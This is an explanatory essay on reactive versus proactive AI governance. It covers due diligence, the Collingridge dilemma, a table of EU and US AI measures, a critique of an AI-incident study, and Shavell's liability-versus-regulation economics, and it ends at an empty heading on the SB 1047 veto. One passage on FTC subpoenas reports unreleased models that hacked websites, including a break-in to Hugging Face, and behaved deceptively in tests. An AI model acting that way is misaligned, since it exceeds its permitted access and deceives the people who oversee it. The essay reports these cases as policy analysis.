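# Reactive and Proactive AI Governance: What Mandated Due Diligence Can and Cannot Do

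## What do reactive governance, proactive governance and due diligence mean?

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, enforcement practices and company policies that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. It is reactive when legislators, regulators or courts respond to a harm that has occurred with a new rule or an enforcement action. It is proactive, or anticipatory, when legislators adopt a rule for a harm that has not yet occurred, or not yet at scale. When laws place a duty on AI developers in advance, it is most often due diligence, which means looking for the risks of their own activity, reducing them, tracking the results and reporting on them. Much of the debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

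Food safety illustrates the main instruments. Suppose a company that makes ready meals writes a hygiene plan listing the points where bacteria could get into the food and what staff must do at each one. An official inspects the plant to check that the kitchen follows the plan. If a contaminated batch reaches the shops anyway, the company recalls it, and customers who fell ill may sue for damages. Lawyers call the plan and the inspection ex ante measures because they apply before any harm, and the lawsuit an ex post measure because it comes afterwards. The recall falls in between because some people are already sick, but it is meant to prevent more illness.

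### What prompted a rule, and when its duty applies

People may call a law "reactive" because of its origin, meaning that legislators acted on a harm rather than a forecast, or because of its operation, meaning that companies answer for harm afterwards but have no duty to prevent it. Because origin and operation are separate, it is clearest to use "reactive" and "proactive" for a rule's origin and "ex ante" and "ex post" for when its duty applies, which gives four combinations.

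| | The duty applies before harm (ex ante) | The duty applies after harm (ex post) |
|---|---|---|
| **A past harm prompted the rule** | After an outbreak of food poisoning, legislators require every plant to keep a hygiene plan | After an outbreak, legislators make it easier for customers who fall ill to sue |
| **A forecast prompted the rule** | Before anyone has fallen ill from a new ingredient, a regulator tells plants to test it | Before anyone has fallen ill, legislators decide who will pay if the new ingredient proves harmful |

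Lawmakers very often respond to a harm by imposing a safety duty that applies before the next one. In 1937 a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide killed about a hundred Americans because its maker had dissolved the drug in a poisonous solvent. The following year Congress required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. Although Congress was reacting to the deaths, calling the law reactive can be misleading because the duty it places on drug companies is proactive.

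Pairing a forecast with an ex post duty is less familiar, but it matters for AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), a paper in favour of rules that generate evidence about AI risks, lists fifteen measures that governments could adopt without waiting for that evidence. One would require developers to register their most advanced systems with a public body, which is an ex ante duty. Another would require them to report substantial incidents, which is an ex post duty because they have nothing to report until something goes wrong.

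Real cases are less clear-cut than the table. Legislators may respond to a small harm with a rule aimed mainly at a much larger one they expect. A rule and its enforcement can also fall into different categories. For example, a country may adopt hygiene rules before any outbreak but inspect only plants that have already made people ill.

### Due diligence: care, process and the absence of a guarantee

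The phrase "due diligence" has one history in law and another in business. As Bonnitcha and McCorquodale recount in *The Concept of 'Due Diligence' in the UN Guiding Principles*, Roman law held people liable for accidental harm if they fell short of the standard of a *diligens paterfamilias*, roughly a prudent head of a household. The standard was objective, so a person's intentions did not decide liability, and what counted as prudent depended on the circumstances. The "reasonable man" of English law descends from this figure, as does much of the modern law of negligence, under which people are liable for harm they cause by taking too little care.

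In business, due diligence usually means the investigation a company carries out before buying another one. The buyer examines the other company's contracts, finances, staff agreements and possible legal claims to decide whether to go ahead and at what price. This kind of due diligence is a procedure that protects the buyer.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, combine the two meanings. They ask companies to assess their actual and potential effects on people's rights, act on the findings, track the response and communicate what they have done. Bonnitcha and McCorquodale object that the text switches between a standard of conduct and a process for managing risk, which leaves companies unsure how far their responsibility extends and when they must provide a remedy. Under their proposal, a company would have to remedy its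 own violations however diligent it had been, and its diligence would count only where third parties did the harm.

John Ruggie, who developed the principles, and his legal adviser John Sherman rejected this in a reply also titled *The Concept of 'Due Diligence' in the UN Guiding Principles* (Ruggie and Sherman, 2017). They argue that the principles establish their own concept of due diligence, based on a social norm rather than state law. They say it covers the whole life of a project, while commercial due diligence covers a single transaction, and is meant to identify risks to people rather than to the company. They may well be right about their own text, but the worry returns once a statute makes due diligence compulsory, because a regulator or court then has to decide whether a company complies by completing the steps or by taking enough care. A developer that produces every report but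 tests carelessly would comply under the first reading but not the second.

Due diligence does not guarantee safety on either reading. Bonnitcha and McCorquodale cite a 1990 arbitration between a foreign investor and Sri Lanka, in which the tribunal equated due diligence with reasonable steps to avoid harm. The tribunal contrasted this with an absolute obligation to prevent damage, under which any damage brings strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault. In the food plant example, a plant that tests carefully and still ships one bad batch may have met its duty of diligence, while a plant that never tests has breached it even if nobody falls ill. Under strict liability, the first plant would be liable for harm from the bad batch, and the second would not be liable unless its food harmed someone.

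Due diligence can still help a company in court. According to the UN commentary, which Global NAPs reproduces in *Guiding Principle 17*, it lets a company show that it took every reasonable step to avoid involvement in an abuse, but companies should not assume that this alone will clear them of liability.

The OECD (2026), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has adapted due diligence to AI in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The guidance describes due diligence as an ongoing process that is "both proactive and reactive", with six steps that run from setting policy to remedying actual harm. The guidance is voluntary, so due diligence is mandatory only where a law requires it.

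### Process rules and substantive rules

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the paper's food example, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation.

The distinction between what and how leaves a grey area. A rule that the ready-meal plant must heat chicken to a set temperature concerns how it cooks, but the plant can't comply just by reporting that its chicken is undercooked. It is clearer to distinguish process rules, which require assessment, records or reports, from substantive rules, which require or forbid particular conduct or products. Both kinds of rule can cover the same subject, such as shutting down AI systems. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* suggests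 that governments make developers document what procedures they have, if any, for shutting down their most advanced systems. This would be a process rule, because a developer with no such procedures could comply by saying so. A rule that every developer must be able to shut its systems down would be substantive.

Due diligence is mostly a matter of process. The duty to reduce the risks a developer finds is partly substantive, but the law commonly lets the developer choose how to reduce them and, within reason, by how much. A regulator can quickly check whether an assessment exists, but judging whether the safeguards were good enough takes expertise and an agreed standard. Process rules are also usually cheaper to comply with, which is one reason people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can sometimes agree on them.

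### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described the difficulty of writing such rules in advance in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, people have to foresee them and be able to change the technology, and Collingridge thought they could seldom do both at once. In a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), he writes that early in a technology's life "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, but that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

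Collingridge used the car as his example. As Croy explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), people in 1908 could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but they could not have foreseen air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Later generations could see these effects but found change hard, because technologies come to depend on one another and altering one means altering many.

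Collingridge thought early prediction hopeless and recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to undo. Genus and Stirling point out that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his remedies, which also include keeping several technical options open. Croy objects that the main remedy still requires some forecasting. Making decisions easy to correct costs money, and if nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have worked out how much monitoring it was worth paying for. Croy's answer is that predictability is a matter of degree. The electric car was also new in 1990, but people could predict its effects far better than people in 1908 could predict those of the car.

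The record since 1980 supports a weaker version of Collingridge's dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, restates the dilemma as a tension between knowledge and control and compares it with about forty years of managing environmental and safety risks. Many new technologies caused harm in familiar ways, so regulators understood the pollutants even when the factory was new. According to the article, nuclear power, which Collingridge saw as the clearest case of his dilemma, has a remarkably good safety record apart from Chernobyl because it has layers of backup protection and a small number of sites under competent operators.

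The article offers less hope about newly identified causes of harm, risks that depend heavily on social and political responses to an innovation, and technologies whose capabilities are diffuse and poorly defined. General-purpose AI fits at least the last two descriptions. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) adds the "pacing problem", the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change, and notes that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after it was widely deployed.

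Anticipatory governance, in the academic sense, is an attempt to ease the dilemma. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), a framework for measuring how prepared countries are for possibly sentient AI, cites David Guston's definition of it as a society's capacity to manage emerging technologies while it still can. The methods go beyond legislation. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of expert views on European AI policy, mentions scanning for early signs of change, writing scenarios, trying out products under a regulator's supervision, and giving laws an expiry date so that legislators must review them. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, report the criticism that regulating by forecast takes a technology's adoption for granted and can hide the harms that are hardest to quantify, including those that fall on marginalised groups.

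A due diligence duty deals with the dilemma by handing part of the forecasting to the developer. Legislators can require the developer to look for harms its model might cause without having to know what those harms are. This helps when little is known, but it makes the law's value depend on how hard the developer looks and what it does with what it finds.

### Documents, decisions and outcomes

A rule can change documents, decisions or outcomes. In the food plant, a new law may produce a thicker hygiene plan (a document), lead the manager to stop the line for cleaning or throw away a doubtful batch (decisions), or reduce the number of customers who fall ill (an outcome). For AI developers, the documents include safety frameworks, which are published accounts of how a company will assess and manage severe risks from its models, and risk reports. The most important decisions are whether to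 delay a release, spend more on testing or security, or withhold a model altogether. The outcomes are fewer or smaller harms.

Anyone can read a published framework, but it is harder to tell whether a law changed a company's decisions. Those decisions happen inside the company, and crediting the law with one means knowing what the company would have done otherwise. A developer may, for example, delay a model for commercial reasons and describe the delay as caution. Effects on outcomes are harder still to establish, especially for rare disasters. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* notes that the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986. A year with few reported incidents may reflect good precautions, luck or poor reporting, and a new reporting duty can increase recorded harm even as actual harm falls.

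A change at one level also does not reliably cause a change at the next. Symbolic compliance means producing the required documents or offices without changing the underlying decisions. Formal assessments of new technologies and of environmental impact are precedents for this. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, they rarely guided decisions in advance as their designers had hoped, and instead shifted to easier questions or became largely procedural requirements. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar danger with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. These systems cannot reliably explain their own behaviour, so companies struggle to correct them, and governance may become formal compliance without substantive control.

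A real decision can also address the wrong source of risk. For example, a food plant may spend heavily on air filters when the bacteria come in on the raw chicken.

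## Does AI governance mostly react to harm?

People often complain that governments act on AI only after someone gets hurt. A proper test of this claim would list every AI rule and enforcement action in several countries and record what prompted each one. The table below does this for only eight well-known measures from the European Union and the United States. They were hand-picked and lean towards measures that made headlines, so the table can't show how common each kind of measure is.

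| Measure | Date | What prompted it | When its main duty applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as first proposed | April 2021 | Mostly a forecast, with some harms already known | Before harm |
| US export controls on AI chips | October 2022 | Mostly a forecast about China's military | Before harm |
| EU AI Act, chapter on general-purpose models | Added in negotiations, adopted June 2024 | A new product, ChatGPT | Before harm |
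| US Take It Down Act | Signed May 2025 | Harm to known victims | Mostly after harm |
| California's SB 53 on frontier AI | Signed September 2025 | A forecast of catastrophe | Mostly before harm |
| California's SB 243 on companion chatbots | Signed October 2025 | The deaths of two teenagers | Mostly before harm |
| FTC subpoenas to AI companies | October 2026 | Safety incidents, at least in part | After harm |
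| California's freeway ban on Waymo | November 2026 | Near misses | Before harm |

### Rules that followed a harm

The Take It Down Act is the clearest example in the table of a law made in reaction to harm. Elliston Berry was 14 when a boy at her school used AI to make realistic fake sexual images, or deepfakes, of her. Senator Ted Cruz, who wrote the bill, said that Berry and her mother inspired it. They had come to his office after Snapchat refused for nearly a year to remove an image, according to AM 920 The Answer's *President Trump signs Take It Down Act, addressing nonconsensual deepfakes*. The Act makes it a crime to publish real or AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent, and gives online platforms 48 hours to remove such images after a victim asks.

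President Trump signed the Act on 19 May 2025. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, began enforcing the removal duty a year later. By then, an Ohio man had pleaded guilty and become the first person convicted under the Act, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Klobuchar Mark One Year of TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026).

Congress was also reacting to the failure of earlier laws, which were themselves reactions to harm. In 2022 it had given victims the right to sue whoever published such images, and nearly every state had its own law on the subject. The Senate Commerce Committee explained in *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump's Desk* that lawsuits were slow and expensive, that it was not always clear who had published an image, and that victims struggled to get websites to remove it. The Act's main duties still apply after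 the harm, because a platform has nothing to remove until someone posts an image. However, platforms had to set up a process for removal requests in advance.

California's SB 243 also followed harm to children, but most of its duties apply before harm occurs, like the drug-testing duty that Congress created after the sulfanilamide deaths. The law covers companion chatbots, which businesses market as company for lonely people. Its author, State Senator Steve Padilla, cited two teenagers who had died by suicide. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, had formed a romantic attachment to a chatbot, and ChatGPT had allegedly encouraged the suicide of Adam Raine, a Californian. Setzer's mother testified for the bill at several hearings. Padilla learned of Raine's death in August 2025 and then wrote to every member of the state legislature.

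According to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, companies that run these chatbots must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. They must also remind minors that they are talking to an AI, keep sexual content away from them, and report every year on the connection between chatbot use and suicidal thinking. Families can sue companies that break the law, which adds an ex post remedy. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, less than two years after Setzer's death. In 2026 the legislature passed Adam's Law, a broader bill on children and chatbots that the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children* describes as the most comprehensive of its kind in the country.

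### Near misses and investigations

Regulators can also react before anyone gets hurt. On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo, a driverless taxi company, from the state's freeways. Three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction zone on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were trying to block Interstate 280. The DMV called Waymo's freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). Waymo replied that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. The DMV was reacting to these incidents, but the harm it feared, a car hitting a construction worker, had not happened.

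The ban came after milder measures had failed. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, paused them in May 2026 because its cars were driving onto closed sections of road, and began to resume them on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports 13 incidents before the pause and a resulting recall of 4,000 vehicles. The DMV noted that cars entered a construction zone again in the autumn despite the earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

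The DMV could act quickly because California has an ex ante rule that requires companies to hold a permit before they carry passengers in driverless cars. In April 2026, the state strengthened the safety criteria for these permits and its powers to collect data and enforce the rules, as the DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The permit requirement also puts the burden of proof on the company. To get back onto the freeways, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

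The FTC's investigation of AI companies is harder to classify. On 14 October 2026 the agency sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that each runs to more than 50 pages and asks for marketing materials, privacy policies, and documents about security incidents and safeguards. Companies had recently disclosed several incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, so the subpoenas look like a response to those incidents.

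However, the FTC began its investigation before the best-known disclosure. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that the inquiry had already begun by then, and *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) dates its launch to before the OpenAI incident. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas but declined to comment further, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Recent incidents appear to have shaped what the FTC asked for, but the agency has not explained why it opened the investigation.

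The FTC did not need a new AI law for this because it used its existing authority over unfair and deceptive practices. A general law lets an agency respond to harms that lawmakers did not foresee, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

### A study of 480 AI failures

A handful of cases can't show what usually happens when an AI system fails. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, 2026) looked for patterns in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures and harms. They started with 1,365 records and limited the study to incidents from 2020 to 2026. Keyword searches and manual review for relevance left 1,123 incidents. They then removed malicious misuse and pure misinformation, which left 568, and scams, impersonation, copyright disputes and other marginal cases, which left 480.

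The researchers then used software to search the reports for signs that companies had followed the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) and the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US standards agency NIST. They counted words about recalls or shutdowns, for example, as evidence that a company had withdrawn its system. For each provision they considered applicable, they rated the incident as compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or lacking sufficient evidence.

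The results seem to support the complaint. Outsiders, such as journalists, users, researchers and regulators, revealed 456 of the 480 incidents (95%), and companies' own monitoring caught the other 24. In 57.5% of cases someone recalled, suspended or removed the system, typically after the harm and under outside pressure. Only 9.4% of incidents had evidence of continuous monitoring, and 0.4% had evidence of a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires before high-risk uses of personal data.

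The study also found a large gap in compliance between incidents that companies caught themselves and those that outsiders exposed. Under the AI Act's duty to monitor systems already on the market, 87.5% of the internally detected incidents (21 of 24) were at least partly compliant, compared with 5.3% of the others (24 of 456). The gap was narrower under the NIST framework, at 95.8% against 58.1%. Using the 24 internal cases as a stand-in for proactive governance, Mumtaz and colleagues suggest that compliance with the AI Act could rise from below 10% to above 85%, though they caution that this is not a causal estimate.

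These figures should be heavily discounted. The database contains only failures that became public. If a company notices a fault and fixes it quickly, journalists are unlikely to hear of it, so the 95% figure probably understates how often companies catch their own mistakes, as Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge. Harms that precautions prevented don't appear in the database at all. Someone who studied food safety only through newspaper reports of outbreaks would conclude that hygiene plans never work. The recall figure has a similar weakness, because withdrawing a system after an incident is reactive by definition.

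The study also tends to treat missing information as non-compliance. The researchers rated 77.1% of incidents as non-compliant with the AI Act's monitoring duty because the reports showed no evidence of monitoring, even though the study had a category for insufficient evidence. But a reporter who covers a chatbot's dangerous advice has little reason to describe how the developer monitors the chatbot.

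The 0.4% figure for impact assessments is even weaker. The GDPR does not require companies to publish their assessments, so news reports would rarely mention one. The paper's table of coding rules covers nine provisions but not the one on impact assessments, so readers can't tell how the researchers looked for these assessments. The figure also represents two incidents out of 480, although the paper treats the GDPR as applicable to only 219.

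Many of the rules did not bind the companies when the incidents happened. As adopted in June 2024, the EU's AI Act would apply its monitoring duty from August 2026 at the earliest. The study applies that duty to incidents from 2020 onwards and appears to apply it to the whole sample, although the Act imposes it only on high-risk systems within its reach. NIST's framework is voluntary, so companies can depart from it without breaking any law. "Non-compliant" in this study therefore often means that public reports did not show a company meeting a standard that was not legally required.

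The gap between internal and external detection comes partly from how the researchers coded the incidents. They used the way an incident came to light as one of their signs of monitoring, so a fault that a company's own monitoring caught was likely to count as compliant. They report a probability below 0.001 that chance alone would produce such a gap, but a statistical test can't correct for a link that the coding rules created. They leave checking the automated coding against expert judgement to future research.

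The study still supports the narrower finding that outsiders usually expose the AI failures that become public, and that the systems often come off the market or out of service afterwards. This is evidence about how people discover and handle failures, but it can't show why legislators adopt rules. The study also leaves out malicious misuse, the kind of harm that led to the Take It Down Act.

### Laws that came before the harm

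Laws about the most capable models are the best counterexamples to the complaint that AI governance mostly reacts to harm. California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, became law in 2025, as did New York's similar RAISE Act. Illinois approved another such law, SB 315, in 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI policies by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the American bills define catastrophe by thresholds of roughly 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion in damage. No AI model had caused a disaster on that scale when legislators passed these laws.

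The EU began earlier, with a European Commission white paper in February 2020 and a proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal included duties for systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. Its explanatory memorandum cites general risks to safety and fundamental rights rather than any one disaster. Some of these harms had already occurred. In January 2021 the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which tax officials, partly guided by a risk-scoring algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud. The proposal was anticipatory mainly because it covered many uses of AI across the EU where comparable harm had not yet appeared, or not at scale.

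The US chip controls of October 2022 were also proactive. They require companies to obtain a licence before selling the most advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said that China was using such technology to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. The controls were therefore partly a response to existing conduct, but their main purpose was to limit military capabilities that China did not yet have.

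In other cases, a new capability prompted officials to act. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no specific duties for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the EU "scrambled to modify its AI Act", as CSIS puts it, and the final text includes a chapter on these models.

Officials in Washington, like those in Brussels, did not wait for a disaster before responding to what a model could do. In April 2026, Anthropic gave limited access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, the White House then briefly considered government review of the most capable models before release. In June it settled for a voluntary scheme, but it also issued an export control directive that blocked people without US citizenship from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable.

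ChatGPT exposed a gap in the EU's foresight, because the Commission had organised its proposal around particular uses of AI and then had to deal with a product that people could use for almost anything. The EU's response was arguably still reactive, but responding to a capability is much better than waiting for victims. Officials have firmer evidence than a forecast alone would give them, and they may still have time to prevent the harm.

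Studying AI early does not guarantee that officials will anticipate its harms. Migineishvili and colleagues found that 31 US states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 had published reports. The researchers conclude that these reports emphasise benefits over risks and tend to discuss risks briefly and vaguely.

The more serious reply is that early laws may require little. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals on frontier AI had failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do had become law. In September 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. The Take It Down Act, by contrast, created a new crime and passed the House 409 to 2. SB 243, which lets families sue, passed the California Assembly 59 to 1.

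Known victims probably make strict duties easier to pass, but the comparison is loose. The Take It Down Act and SB 243 deal with narrow problems, and Meta, Snap and Google supported the Take It Down Act. The chip controls also show that a forecast can lead to strict rules, at least when officials can appeal to national security and act without a new vote in Congress.

### How far the complaint is right

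AI enforcement is largely reactive, since agencies usually need an incident, or at least a suspicion, before they investigate a company or restrict what it does. Legislators also passed SB 243 and the Take It Down Act after children had suffered. But they adopted the main laws on frontier AI (SB 53, the RAISE Act and the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models) before the large-scale harms that those laws are meant to prevent. Of the eight measures in the table, four followed a harm or an incident, although the Waymo incidents injured nobody and the origin of the FTC's investigation is unclear. The other four followed a forecast or a new product. The eight measures were hand-picked, so the even split shows only that both patterns are easy to find.

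The measures split less evenly on when their duties apply. Six of the eight mainly require or forbid something before harm occurs, including SB 243 and the Waymo ban, which both began as reactions. Overall, AI governance is often reactive in origin, especially where the victims are identifiable, but most of the prominent rules aim to prevent the next harm. Legislators have already acted early on frontier AI, so the stronger criticism there is that they have demanded too little.

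## When is it better to act before harm appears?

The case for acting early depends partly on how well liability, the threat of having to pay for harm afterwards, already works. If a company expects to pay for all the harm it causes, it has good reason to prevent that harm, and a safety rule may only add cost. In the standard comparison, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Harvard law and economics professor Steven Shavell names four factors that decide between liability and safety regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether those who cause harm could pay for it, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

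### Shavell's four factors applied to AI

Liability usually makes better use of knowledge about risk, because it lets the company decide which precautions to take, and the company tends to know its own activity best. A regulator who can't see each company's circumstances has to set one standard for all of them. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows that the best single standard suits a company of average risk. Under that standard, safer companies spend too much on care and more dangerous ones spend too little.

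AI developers know far more than officials about how they trained a model and how it behaved in tests, but liability makes a company guard only against risks it recognises. Shavell suggests that regulators may understand some health and environmental risks better than companies do, because judging them takes medical or ecological expertise. The same may be true of some AI risks. A government's weapons scientists, for example, are probably better placed than a software company to judge whether a model's answers would help someone make a dangerous virus.

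The ability to pay matters because a company can't lose more than it owns. Lawyers call a party that can't pay the full damages "judgment proof". Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that this can happen to firms as well as individuals. Shavell (2005) adds that judgment-proof parties take too little care and engage in the harmful activity too often. Besides safety regulation, the remedies he considers are minimum asset requirements and compulsory insurance.

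Whether an AI company can pay for the harm it causes depends on the size of the harm and of the company. Alphabet, Google's parent, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, so it could pay for $10 billion of damage. A start-up could not, and no company could pay for a pandemic. Inability to pay is therefore a reason to use regulation for catastrophes, but much less of a reason to use it for ordinary harms caused by very rich companies.

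Regulation also has an advantage when those who cause harm might escape a lawsuit. Shavell notes that this can happen when a harm is hard to trace, appears only after many years, or is spread so thinly that no victim finds it worthwhile to sue. Some AI harms are easy to trace, for instance when a company has records of its chatbot's conversations with a teenager who died. But victims of an AI-written scam seldom know which model the scammer used. Even if they found out, the developer could argue that the scammer was to blame.

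Liability costs less to administer than regulation because courts deal only with cases where something has gone wrong, while regulators must also check on companies that never harm anyone. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, finds that this advantage is inherent in liability for negligence. The advantage is probably small for frontier AI, because a regulator would have only a handful of companies to check. It would be much larger if regulation covered every business that uses AI.

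The four factors most strongly support early rules when a few developers could cause harm that is too large to pay for or too hard to trace. They give little support for early rules when the harm is ordinary and traceable and the company responsible can afford the damages.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer could cut the chance of a $10 billion harm from 1% to 0.2% by spending $50 million on testing and security before it releases a model. Expected harm would fall from $100 million to $20 million, so the precautions would be worth $80 million to society, $30 million more than they cost.

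The developer, however, compares the $50 million with its own expected savings in damages. In Shavell's model, these depend on the chance that victims sue and on whichever is smaller, the harm or the company's assets:

Saving to the developer = reduction in the chance of harm × chance of a lawsuit × the smaller of harm and assets

| The developer's situation | What $50 million of care saves it | Does it take care? |
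|---|---|---|
| Can pay in full and is certain to be sued | $80 million | Yes |
| Has $3 billion in assets and is certain to be sued | $24 million | No |
| Can pay in full but escapes suit half the time | $40 million | No |
| Has $3 billion in assets and escapes suit half the time | $12 million | No |

For a developer that is certain to be sued, the precautions pay for themselves only if it has at least $6.25 billion in assets. For a developer that can pay damages in full, they do so only if the chance of a lawsuit is at least 62.5%. Below those levels, a regulator that requires the precautions makes society $30 million better off.

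But the regulator may be wrong about the precautions. If the precautions cut the chance of harm by only 0.2 percentage points, they are worth $20 million and the rule wastes $30 million. A developer that was certain to be sued and could pay for all the harm would do better than the regulator if it knew how well the precautions worked, because it would buy only the effective ones. Since the possible gain and the possible loss are both $30 million, the rule is worthwhile on average only if the regulator is more likely to be right than wrong.

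Weak liability is therefore not enough to justify regulation. Shavell gives a numerical example in which different parties could cause anywhere from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm. Liability alone did better than the best single safety standard when each party had $70,000 in assets and a 65% chance of being sued. The standard did better when those figures fell to $60,000 and 50%. Because Shavell made up these numbers, they can't establish when a standard would do better for AI. But they do show that a uniform rule's mistakes can cost more than the failures of a liability system in which some parties aren't sued or can't pay in full.

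### Using liability and regulation together

Governments can regulate companies before harm occurs and also hold them liable afterward. Drug companies, for instance, must test new medicines before selling them and can still be sued if the medicines hurt people. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, give a reason for using both that applies even to companies that can pay damages in full and are certain to be sued. Under negligence law, a company has to choose its precautions before it knows how much care a court will think it should have taken.

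This uncertainty can lead a company to take too much precaution or too little. In the worked example, suppose everyone knows that courts will accept $50 million of precautions as enough. Spending that much spares the developer all of its $100 million in expected damages, which is more than the $80 million that society gains. The developer would even be willing to overspend to be sure of meeting the courts' standard. Now suppose a court is as likely as not to find the developer negligent whatever the developer does. The $50 million of precautions would then save it only $40 million, so it doesn't take them.

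Kolstad and colleagues prove more generally that companies take too much care when they are slightly unsure of the legal standard and too little when they are very unsure. In an earlier version of the paper, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) give genetic engineering as an example of great uncertainty, because scientists knew little about possible accidents and courts would struggle to say how much care was right. Frontier AI looks similar, since courts have had little chance to decide what counts as reasonable care in training or releasing a model.

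A minimum safety standard helps when companies take too little care. Kolstad and colleagues conclude that regulators should set the standard below the ideal level of care, because the threat of lawsuits will push companies above the minimum. They also warn that a standard makes matters worse if companies are already too cautious. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) later found that the argument needs one more assumption, which they call mild.

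Kolstad and colleagues' model leaves out two problems that matter for AI: regulators can make mistakes in setting or enforcing the standard, and companies can go bankrupt. Shavell allows for companies that can't pay, and also finds that regulators can usually set a lower standard when liability backs it up. But if liability is weak enough, no company does more than the standard requires, and regulators should set the standard as high as they would without liability. A modest AI safety law may therefore be enough only where developers fear lawsuits.

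There is also a case for letting safety rules replace some liability. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue that when courts make mistakes, the risk of unpredictable lawsuits discourages useful activity, including innovation. They suggest that companies that meet a safety standard should sometimes pay lower damages or none. AI developers would probably welcome this, but if the regulator required the wrong precautions, developers would have much less reason to take the right ones.

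### Irreversible harm and irreversible rules

Being able to wait changes the calculation. Suppose the costs and benefits in the worked example repeat every year for ten years. The regulator thinks the precautions are equally likely to work well (a net gain of $30 million a year) or badly (a net loss of $30 million a year), and it will find out which after one year.

If legislators can never repeal the rule, adopting it now has an expected value of zero, because they are equally likely to gain or lose $300 million. If they wait a year and adopt the rule only if the precautions work, they have an even chance of nine good years, which is worth $135 million, so waiting is better. But if they can repeal the rule after a year, adopting it now is also worth $135 million, because the first year breaks even on average and they keep the rule only if it works. If they also can learn how well the precautions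 work only by trying them, acting now is better.

This calculation assumes that if a disaster happens during the year of waiting, society can pay for the damage and carry on. That may be true of a hacked payment system, which engineers can rebuild, but nobody can reverse deaths or recall every copy of a dangerous model once its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are online. If the harm is permanent, whatever the regulator learned by waiting comes too late to help. A permanent harm is also likely to be larger. If the harm in the example were valued at more than $25 billion, even the weak precautions would justify their $50 million cost.

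Few rules can be fully reversed. Companies can't recover what they spent on compliance, and a licensing system may drive out small competitors who never return. Consultants and officials whose jobs depend on a rule will also defend it. But a duty to report test results is much easier to undo than a ban on a type of model. The best candidates for early adoption are therefore rules that are easy to undo and guard against permanent harm, which fits Collingridge's preference for decisions that are easy to correct.

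### The veto of SB 1047

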